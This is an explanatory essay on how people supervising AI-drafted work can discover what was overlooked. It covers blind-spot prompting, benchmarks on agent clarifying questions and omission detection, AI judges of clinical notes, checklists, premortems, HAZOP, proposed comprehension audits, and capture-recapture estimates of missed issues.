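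Knowing the question so well could also have made the reviewers less fair. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Africa noted that the agent had missed the point of his own team's paper, though he said he wouldn't include that remark in a review. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, so they can't say how agents would do on other kinds of research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

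Most supervisors won't have spent months on the question they delegate, and many will delegate it because they don't know the field. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying this situation with tasks that specialists can mark reliably but non-specialists can't. Researchers could then compare the two groups' judgements and test which kinds of help narrow the gap.

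## Can an AI point out what its supervisor has not considered?

A supervisor who doesn't know a field can ask the AI system itself for help. The system that drafted the kennel agreement may well have learned a lot about animal boarding licences, but the lawyer asked it only for an agreement. If he had asked what people often overlook when they sell a kennel, it might have mentioned the licence, and he could have rung the council.

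### The blind spot pass

In Anthropic's July 2026 guide to Claude Fable 5, Thariq Shihipar recommends asking this kind of question. Before he starts unfamiliar work, he asks Claude for a "blind spot pass", in which it looks for his unknown unknowns and explains them. He also tells Claude what he already knows so that it can work out what he is likely to be missing. In one of his example prompts, a programmer who has to add a new login method to an application says they know nothing about its login code.

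Shihipar, who was no expert in video, used a similar approach when he edited the launch video for Fable. The picture looked muted. He knew that colour grading would fix it but not what grading involved, so he asked Claude for several versions to choose from. Wentworth's ignorant client would have picked one, but Shihipar realised that he couldn't choose because he didn't know what good grading looked like, so he asked Claude to teach him about it instead.

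Two of his other methods mostly bring out unknown knowns. In an interview, Claude asks him about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, starting with the questions whose answers would change the design most. He also has Claude make a rough prototype that he can react to before it builds the full version. For example, he might ask for four very different layouts for a page of charts, because he can recognise what he wants but can't describe it.

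Once the work is finished, he has Claude quiz him on what it changed, and he accepts the change only if he gets every answer right. The quiz is a good test of whether he understands the work. It is less useful for finding omissions, because Claude writes the questions and may leave out the same things it left out of the work.

Shihipar says Fable is the first model for which the quality of the work depends mainly on how well he can clarify his own unknowns. This is a developer's impression of his employer's product, and he offers no measurements. The Decoder's *Anthropic developer shares prompting tips for Fable 5* also reports it as his opinion. Researchers could test the blind spot pass by giving people an unfamiliar task, letting half of them use the pass, and having specialists count the considerations each group missed.

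### What the supervisor never says

The supervisor also knows things that the AI system doesn't. *AI Assisted Work*, a post for managers on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that managers rarely notice how much their employees find out for themselves. In its example, a manager asks for a memo that uses the last five quarterly earnings reports to recommend a strategy for fixing any shortfalls. A capable employee would know, or find out, how much financial risk the company tolerates. An AI system has only the reports and the request, which probably don't cover this. It can still write a memo that looks thorough and has all the right figures.

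The post's improved request adds that any sign of a future cash shortage is unacceptable, and that the company may draw on its credit lines while recurring revenue stays above a certain level. The post calls a prompt "sufficient" if the agent can finish the work without making an arbitrary choice. To test a prompt, the manager imagines giving it to an expert in the subject who knows nothing about the company.

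This exercise should help with unknown knowns, but it can't be relied on to reveal unknown unknowns, because the post assumes the manager understands what needs to be done. A prompt can also be sufficient but bad. The post counts a request for a login screen that looks like the most popular app on the App Store as sufficient, because it leaves little to guess. But that style may not suit the company.

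Shihipar warns that Claude may follow overly specific instructions even when a different approach would be better. An interview partly avoids this problem because the user doesn't have to guess in advance which facts matter. The kennel lawyer didn't include the planned opening date in his instructions, but he could have supplied it immediately if the system had asked.

### Do models ask when something is missing?

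Shihipar's interviews happen because he asks for them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested how often models ask questions unprompted. It gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user questions. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work and Claude's halfway through. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

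All three models now have successors, which may behave differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests that models rarely ask questions partly because developers mainly train them to answer questions, not to judge when they need to ask one.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when instructions lack different kinds of information. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting who may open a folder. They then made the goal, the context or the constraints vague, or removed them. Five models attempted every version in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), a total of 20,160 runs.

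| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimate for both if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Most agents failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a supervisor would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as usual, but every finished piece of work broke a rule. They rarely asked about constraints, so answering their questions would have helped very little.

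The zero is partly a result of the study's design. Huang and colleagues gave the agents tools that could break the rules, then judged the agents by rules they had removed from the instructions. In a scheduling task, for example, they removed the ban on using certain protected information. An agent could hardly be expected to obey a ban it had never seen, though it could have asked whether it was allowed to use the information. When the constraints were vague instead of absent, agents finished the task and followed them in 33.7% of runs, so even a vague mention helped a great deal.

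The estimates in the last column are also optimistic. Nobody answered the agents' questions in the experiment, so Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result under complete instructions. This assumes that one question would have recovered everything missing from the instructions.

How often agents asked for clarification also depended on the harness, the software around the model. With incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs in the other three. Developers may therefore be able to get an existing model to ask more questions by changing its harness.

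These experiments mostly test for unstated context, because the researchers removed information a real user would presumably have. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks for *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave its question-answering tool the original, complete instructions. The kennel lawyer couldn't have answered a question about the licence, but the question would still have helped him by raising the subject. A benchmark that scores questions by the answers they get could miss this benefit.

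### Finding a gap in a finished document

A supervisor can also ask a model to review finished work. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. In the poetry task, the model had to help a student who was learning a poem and had left out some lines.

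The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. A perfect score is 100%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%. When the researchers added stray lines to documents instead of removing any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores on omissions averaged 56.9% lower.

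Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate one piece of text to another. Attention works only on text that is present, and a gap contains none. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% when the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed a line. This supports their explanation but isn't conclusive, because a marker shows where to look and would make the task easier for any reader. Markers also wouldn't help in reviewing a real draft, since whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing.

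The models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. An ordinary program that compares two files would also have found every missing line. In practice, a reviewer usually has a harder job because they have no complete copy to compare with the draft.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder job in medicine. Some doctors use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Companies often check these notes with an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems.

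The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with a single planted error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in the other 202.

They used a measure called paired discrimination. The judge scores the two notes separately, and the measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, with a tie counting as half:

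paired discrimination = (pairs with the flawed note lower + half the ties) / all pairs

A judge that always ordered the notes correctly would score 1, while one that guessed or gave every note the same mark would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The pattern was similar when two of the designs ran on a model from a different company.

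Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, because a real reviewer gets one note and has to decide whether to flag it. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. The best of the judges that gave a mark out of ten flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second company's model did better, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and no more than 3.6% of complete ones.

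The usual remedies helped little. Fox and colleagues told the judge to look for omissions, changed how it answered, asked it eight times and combined the results, and used a program to search for a better prompt. These changes mostly made the judge more or less likely to flag any note, whether or not something was missing. The weakness may be specific to machines, because physicians in an earlier study missed omissions about as often as they missed wrong facts.

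### Replacing one question with many

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge no text to examine. Fox and colleagues therefore replaced it with a series of questions about particular facts:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the others.
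3. A model checks each fact against the note and records whether it is there.
4. The system looks again at any fact that seems to be absent.
5. It flags the note if a fact graded critical is still absent.

This procedure caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 39.7% of the omissions graded critical, and it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single long prompt that told one model to do both the listing and the checking, with plenty of room to reason, caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much but produced only a score. The longer procedure named the missing fact, which a doctor can check in seconds. One example was an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

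Having a list accounted for only about a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.57 for omissions. It reached 0.63 when its prompt included the list of facts but it still gave one overall mark. A version of the procedure that recorded a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

An overall score can hide a single omission. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so the averages made them hard to tell apart. Similarly, a score of 39 out of 40 for the kennel agreement would be misleading if the missing point was permission to trade.

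The five-step procedure still missed most omissions. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At the rates above, the procedure would flag about 37 of them, along with 23 complete notes, so a flag is well worth following up. But it would miss the other 113. About 12% of unflagged notes would have an omission, compared with 15% of all notes before the check, so the lack of a flag is weak reassurance.

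Both methods did poorly when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared under another heading. The five-step procedure flagged none of the 57 notes with this error, and the single prompt flagged four. These errors may matter less, because a doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact. The five-step procedure was also worse than ordinary judges at noticing added or altered content, so it needs another check alongside it.

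In a set of 261 notes from commercial scribes, the procedure flagged 51.7% of those with a known omission, but also 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had confirmed no errors. Some of the latter may have had real faults that the review had rejected or missed. Even so, anyone who used the procedure would first have to adjust it to their own notes.

Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result. Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, and the researchers designed the five-step procedure themselves. Fox also did the study's main clinical checks. In one of these, he reviewed ten notes where the procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which result came from which, and agreed with the procedure every time. The researchers have released their test notes, prompts and results, so others can repeat the comparison.

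### When there is no transcript

The repair works because the transcript contains the facts that belong in the note. The closest thing the kennel lawyer has to a transcript is his client's emails. A model could list everything in them and check the agreement against the list, which might reveal that nothing in the agreement protects her plan to open on day one. It wouldn't reveal the licence, because she never mentioned one.

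The council's guidance on animal boarding would be a better source, and a list made from it would almost certainly include the licence. Someone would have to think of using it, but a crude question such as "Who regulates kennels?" could lead them to it. Other work, such as the legal research that Williams discusses or a scientist's research on a new question, may have no comparable source.

Without a source, the model has to make the list from what it knows. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models can be much worse at producing a complete list than at judging one item at a time. In one test, they gave a model 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". They asked it to list every word that fitted the rule and, separately, asked about each word. Four Qwen2.5 models had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged single words but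 0.26 to 0.48 when they made the list, even though they had been given every word.

These were fairly old models that had to answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning helped less when the models had to write tests for a program from a description of what it should do. GPT-5.1 didn't improve, and a Claude Opus model's gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10.

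A model can work through 15 words by applying the rule to each, but a program's description doesn't give it a similar rule for deciding what to test. Listing everything that matters in a kennel sale is probably more like writing the tests. If so, a model would answer "Does the buyer need a licence?" more reliably than "What have I missed?", but a lawyer who already knew to ask about the licence would hardly need the model to point it out.

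### Who checks the list?

Suppose the AI system gives the lawyer a list of 20 considerations. He can look into each one, and ruling out a false alarm takes a phone call or an hour's reading. But he has to solve his original problem again to find out whether a twenty-first is missing. He could ask a model to review the list, but models also have trouble detecting omissions. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of correct answers, the models reviewing the lists detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

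The list can still be useful even if nobody can prove that it is complete. If it includes the licence, it has saved the sale. The danger is that the lawyer will treat it as complete, as the garage mechanics largely did with a fault tree that left out the ignition.

The length of a list is a poor guide to its quality. In *One note in three*, a separate audit of three AI scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had some models propose possible errors and others decide which were real. They had a sample reviewed under two sets of instructions, using the same models and evidence. When told to reject anything that could reasonably be rejected, the reviewing models kept 9.3% of the possible errors, compared with 79.0% under a lenient instruction. If a blind spot pass finds only three problems, the reason may therefore be a cautious prompt rather than a sound agreement. The lawyer could ask once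 for anything that might stop the sale and again for every possible concern, then see what appears only on the longer list.

He can also try the system on a case he understands. Chen and colleagues did something similar with tests that models had written for computer programs. Most of the tests wrongly rejected correct programs, so the researchers ran each set on a program they knew to be correct and discarded the set if it rejected that program. For most of the models, the rate of wrongful rejection fell from between 58 and 92% to 5% or less, though most sets of tests were discarded. The lawyer could ask for a blind spot pass on a café sale he handled last year and check whether it mentions the problems that came up. If it missed them, he would have good reason to distrust the system's list for the kennel. He would learn less from a pass that found them all, because the system might be better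 at reviewing café sales.

A supervisor can also ask a second model for its own list, but the two models may miss the same things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writing the agreement leaves out the licence in 10 sales out of 100, and the reviewing model leaves it off its list in 20. If the omissions are unrelated, both models will miss the licence in about 2 sales. But if the reviewer's 20 include 7 of the writer's 10, the licence will be missing from 7 agreements, even though each model leaves it out just as often as before.

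In the audit of AI scribes, one model flagged errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes, and a more lenient model from another company flagged 54.8%. When Fox and colleagues added the lenient model to the strict one as a second opinion, with a third model to settle disagreements, the share of notes flagged rose by only one percentage point. But both reviewers were judging errors that the strict model had already proposed, so the experiment shows little about whether the lenient model would have proposed different ones.

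The misplaced facts in the clinical notes are a clearer example of a shared blind spot. The five-step procedure flagged none of those notes, even when a different company's model did the checking. Adding reviewers helps only when they miss different errors, as in Litvak's test, where the AI reviewers together found more planted errors than the best one did alone.

A different source of information may help the kennel lawyer more than a different model would. Giving even the same system the council's licensing guidance would put the missing consideration in its input, and the licensing officer would probably raise it without being asked.

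## Which procedures find missed considerations, and can the remainder be estimated?

The licensing officer knows about lapsed licences because earlier buyers have been caught out by them. If somebody had written that experience down, the lawyer could have used it without knowing whom to ask. A checklist for small business sales with a line reading "licences and permits" would probably have prompted him to ring the council.

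### What checklists achieved in surgery

The best-known evidence on checklists comes from operating theatres. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals, from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared patients who had surgery before the hospitals adopted the checklist with those who had it afterwards. Deaths and complications fell sharply, and thousands of hospitals later adopted the checklist.

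Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied a whole province that adopted checklists within about two years. At each of 101 hospitals, they compared operations from a three-month period before the change with operations from a three-month period after it, more than 200,000 in total.

| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 101 Ontario hospitals (Urbach and colleagues) |
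|---|---|---|
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. If the checklist had cut deaths there by the same proportion as in 2009, the death rate would have dropped to about 0.38%, well below the range consistent with Urbach and colleagues' data (0.60 to 0.70%). A smaller benefit is still possible.

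The difference may have more than one cause. Ontario's patients had fewer complications to prevent in the first place, perhaps partly because about 60% of them had day surgery. Staff may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, which the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape found hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

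The checklist may never have been the main cause of the 2009 improvement. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that outcomes improved even though teams didn't complete every item, and describes a debate over whether the checklist or the accompanying change in culture was responsible. Urbach and colleagues found that only studies that included team training or a broader safety system had matched the 2009 results. But 97 of the 101 hospitals in their own study had used a special programme to introduce the checklist, so it doesn't seem that just any training is enough. Neither study assigned hospitals to use the checklist at random, so other causes could have affected the results of both.

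Surgical checklists protect mostly against inattention, because teams already know to confirm the patient's identity and count the sponges. A lawyer who has never heard of kennel licences could gain more from a checklist, because it could include something he didn't know to check. But he could tick "licences and permits" after only glancing at the seller's framed certificate. A question that requires a written response, such as "Who licenses this business, and what did they tell you about the sale?", is harder to answer without investigating.

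Length is also a problem. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in real use. A short list suits an operation that a hospital performs every day, but it can't include every permit that an unusual business might need. The list also makes anything it omits easier to overlook, as the ignition was for the garage mechanics.

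### Starting from the failure

A premortem is a way to look for missed considerations without a list. Before work begins, the organiser tells everyone to imagine that the project has already failed. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why, the group hears all the reasons, and someone revises the plan. People work alone first because the first person to speak would otherwise set everyone else thinking along the same lines.

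Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's *Back to the Future* (1989), in which participants explained past or future events that were either certain or merely possible. Participants gave more reasons when the event was certain, but setting it in the past rather than the future made little difference by itself. The study examined how many reasons people gave and of what kind. It didn't test whether those reasons would turn out to be right, so it doesn't support Klein's claim about correctly identifying them.

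More reasons are still useful to someone who just hasn't thought of a possibility. "It is the morning after completion and the kennel is shut. Why?" helps the lawyer much more than "Is anything missing?", because he can picture a locked gate and ask who might have locked it. He has to choose the right failure, though. If he imagined that the buyer had run out of money, he would probably think of rent and wages instead. Imagining a failure also won't tell him about a statute he has never heard of.

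Chemical engineers use a more laborious method, the hazard and operability study, which grew out of work at the British company ICI in the 1960s. A team divides a plant into parts, such as pipes and tanks, and states what each is supposed to do. It then applies a fixed set of guide words to each part. For a coolant pipe, "none" means no flow, "more" means too much and "less" means too little. For each realistic deviation, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences, and checks whether anything would prevent them or raise an alarm.

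The method isn't limited to pipes, and the kennel sale could go through it too.

| Part of the sale | Guide word | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs arriving on the first day | None | What could stop the buyer taking in any dogs? |
| Dogs arriving on the first day | More | Has the seller accepted more bookings than there are pens? |
| The two employees | Less | Can she open if only one of them stays? |
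| The rent | More | Can the landlord raise it when the lease changes hands? |

The first question could lead a team to the licence even though nobody put licences on the list of parts. The question works because that row describes what the business does. A team that listed only the draft's clauses would ask whether there was too much or too little warranty, and might never think of the council.

Systematic questioning is slow. Applying five guide words to each of ten parts produces 50 questions, most of them unproductive, and a tired team will start answering "not applicable". Decades of use in the chemical industry suggest that engineers find the effort worthwhile. Measuring what the method misses is harder, because it would require a plant with an already complete list of hazards.

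### Adding people who know other things

A single careful reader misses many problems. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a review of software inspections, in which programmers read code or design documents to look for faults. The inspections found 57% of the faults on average. They also describe an experiment in which teams of two or four inspectors did significantly better than a single inspector, but teams of four did little better than teams of two.

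The third and fourth inspectors may have added little because they knew much the same things as the first two. The knowledge of a council officer, an accountant and somebody who has run a kennel would overlap less than that of three general practitioners. Reviewers should also read the draft separately before they discuss it, for the same reason that people work alone in a premortem.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, recommend dividing the supervision of AI systems in a similar way. In their example of a hospital that uses AI to read head scans, a senior radiologist checks the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for changes in the system's performance over time. Each can notice things the other can't. They stress that somebody must assign these tasks explicitly. Otherwise, each reviewer can easily assume that a worrying detail is someone else's job.

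### A proposal to examine the supervisors

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if none of them understands the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an audit for companies that use AI to develop AI. It would test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, using something like a doctoral oral exam.

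Independent auditors who work inside the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the people who did it, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. For perhaps ninety minutes, the team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. The team can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Someone on the team has to be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no one person has to know everything.

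The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. If it fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of all the work would fail, and they choose n pieces at random, the chance that they catch at least one failure is

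1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only one piece in twenty would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore intend the audits to detect widespread loss of understanding, and want auditors to look for warning signs when failures are rarer.

Nobody has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues published the idea in October 2026 and call the lack of real-world experience a meaningful limitation. They propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, which would take around 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's. They admit that if the pilot found few gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. One way to tell would be to audit a few people on work they had nothing to do with, since they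 ought to fail.

There is evidence that code reviewers are stretched. In a large sample of open-source AI projects, regular contributors' output of code rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. By the end of that period, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on code that showed signs of AI use as they had on code in general at the start, and 46% as many on other code. Comments per line would fall by about this much if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on almost three times as much code. The figures are therefore consistent with reviewers spreading the same attention over more code, but they don't measure how well anyone understood it.

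Comprehension audits would also miss some unknown unknowns by design. Under the grading rules, an error of scientific judgement doesn't count as a failure of comprehension, although the auditors should mention it in their recommendations. A team that fully understood its experiment but had never thought of an important objection could pass. The kennel lawyer would probably also pass, because he could explain every clause in the agreement. He would risk failing only if the auditor thought to ask what the buyer needed to open.

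### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

All these procedures produce a list of problems, but the supervisor also wants to know how many problems the list misses. Biologists have a method for answering a very similar question.

To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later catch more. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake. If few are marked, there are probably many fish that nobody has caught. Software engineers borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults reviewers have missed. They treat each reviewer as a catch and each fault as a fish.

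Say reviewer A finds 12 issues in a draft, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. A has found 6 of B's 10, or 60%. If A is equally good at finding everything else, A's 12 issues are 60% of the total, so the total is 20.

The same result comes from sorting the issues into four groups. El-Emam and Laitenberger derive it this way.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 6 | 6 |
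| A missed it | 4 | ? |

If the reviewers work independently, B should find the same proportion of the issues that A missed as of those that A found. B found as many of A's issues as B missed, 6 and 6, so the second row should also divide equally. That puts 4 in the empty cell. In general:

issues both missed = (found by A only × found by B only) / found by both = 6 × 4 / 6 = 4

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

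Together the reviewers have found 16 issues, so about 4 remain. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, especially when the numbers are this small.

| Issues on both lists | Found altogether | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 17.1 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

If the two lists share no items, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids this by adding 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracting 1 from the result, which gives 19.4 for the original example. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations of two-person inspections, Chapman's version was the best of six methods for deciding whether to inspect a document again, and it was better than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

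### How the estimates did when somebody knew the answer

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from real reviewers, which made for a more realistic test than simulated reviewers, whose behavior is set by the programmer. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read requirements documents containing between 15 and 29 faults known to the researchers. Briand and colleagues combined their results into hundreds of imaginary teams of different sizes, then compared each team's estimate of the number of faults with the true number.

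With two inspectors, the standard formula typically underestimated the number of faults by 45%, so it would estimate about 11 for a document with 20. With three inspectors, it underestimated by 34%. Some other methods came closer on average but were occasionally far off, with one estimate fifteen times the real number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough for teams of fewer than four inspectors.

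The standard formula underestimates the total number of issues when some are harder to find than others. For example, if there are 10 easy issues, each of which a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, each with a 10% chance, two reviewers working independently will find about 10 issues each. About 8.2 of these will be the same, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12, which would mean that almost nothing is left to find. But about 8 of the 20 issues remain, nearly all of them hard.

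For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife, which allows for differences in difficulty. It pays attention to the issues that only one person found, since these suggest that there are others nobody found. In its simplest form, with k reviewers:

total = issues found + ((k − 1) / k) × issues that only one reviewer found

If four reviewers find 16 issues between them, and 8 of these appear on only one list, the estimated total is 16 + ¾ × 8 = 22. With four inspectors, this kind of estimate was typically within 20% of the true number, though individual teams' estimates could be much further off. Most supervisors don't have four qualified people to read every draft. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) found that most studies had recommended the same method, but that experience of using it in real projects was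 still needed.

People's own guesses can also be surprisingly accurate. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the faults they had found. The median error was zero, so their guesses were too high about as often as too low, though any one guess could still be wrong. The inspectors did much better than the Boggle players, perhaps because they had seen later tests expose faults that earlier inspections missed and had learned roughly how many to expect. The comparison can't show that this was the reason.

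A supervisor can also plant faults and see how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 12 real ones, they seem to be catching three quarters of all faults, which suggests there are 16 real ones. Programmers have used this method since the 1970s. It fails when the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones, which critics say they usually are. The planted faults also can't include a kind that nobody has considered, because someone had to think of them to plant them.

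### Why agreement can mislead

If the reviewers who found 12 and 10 issues had shared 9 instead of 6, the estimated total would have been about 13. They would have found 13 between them, so they would seem to have missed almost nothing. But they might agree this closely because they went to the same law school, used the same checklist or are two copies of one AI model. Such a pair finds fewer distinct issues than a less similar pair would, yet their greater overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many remain.

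Reviewers with different specialities cause the opposite error. If a tax adviser finds 12 issues, a licensing officer finds 10, and only one issue is on both lists, the formula gives a total of 120. More likely, the overlap is small because each looked at a different part of the sale. A supervisor should want reviewers who find different things, but the estimate is least reliable for that mix.

Capture-recapture estimates how many issues these reviewers could have found but happened to miss. It leaves out issues that neither reviewer could ever notice. If the draft contains five more issues of that kind, the reviewers' counts are still 12 and 10, with 6 in common, so the formula still gives 20 when the true total is 25. It would also give 20 if there were 50 of them.

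A supervisor learns little about whether the work is complete when similar reviewers agree, and more when they disagree. If two people with the same training read the same contract and list quite different issues, each has evidently missed a good deal, and a third reading is likely to find more.

### When nobody can estimate the remainder

The lawyer has one client, one draft and perhaps one colleague, so these formulas won't help him much. He can still arrange the sale so that an overlooked problem does less damage. The catch-all "something I have not thought of" is a good enough reason to do that, even though it doesn't identify what to fix.

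**Small trials.** A company can let an AI system answer 30 customers before it answers 30,000. The formula for the audits applies here too. A fault that affects one customer in ten has about a 4% chance of staying hidden through 30 independent trials, while one that affects one in a hundred has a 74% chance. A trial also has to include whatever triggers the fault, so a trial in June won't reveal a bug that appears on 29 February. If the buyer ran the kennel for a month while the seller still owned it, everything might go perfectly, because the licence lapses only when the owner changes.

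**Reversible steps.** A programmer can keep the old version of a program and switch back if the new one misbehaves. The kennel buyer could sign first and complete later, with a right to withdraw, or agree that the seller will take the business back if she can't open within a month. The seller may want a higher price for rights like these, and they are worth less when the damage comes before anyone notices. Nobody can recall a confidential file once an AI agent has emailed it to the wrong client, and a silent defect may come to light only after the right to withdraw has expired. Careful review is therefore most valuable just before a step that can't be undone.

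A **reserve** is money or time set aside without a named purpose. After the 1968 review of weapons projects, a contractor could sensibly have budgeted for technical revisions without knowing what they would be. The size of a reserve should be based on how similar jobs turned out, because a sum based only on the risks someone can list leaves out the risks they can't. If comparable buyers had typically spent £15,000 more than they planned, and the unluckiest £40,000 more, the kennel buyer could keep £40,000 back. She should hold it apart from the money for problems she already expects, or she will spend it on the new fence. A reserve would pay her rent and wages while she waited for the licence, but it wouldn't bring back customers who had taken their dogs elsewhere.

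**A specialist's review** may cost less than any of these procedures, since an hour may be enough. A specialist who starts from the draft may stay within its topics, so the lawyer would do better to describe the sale first and ask what usually goes wrong when a kennel changes hands. He can write down the answers, compare them with the agreement, and only then ask the specialist to read it. He should do this before the client signs, while the contract can still allow for a three-month wait for a licence.
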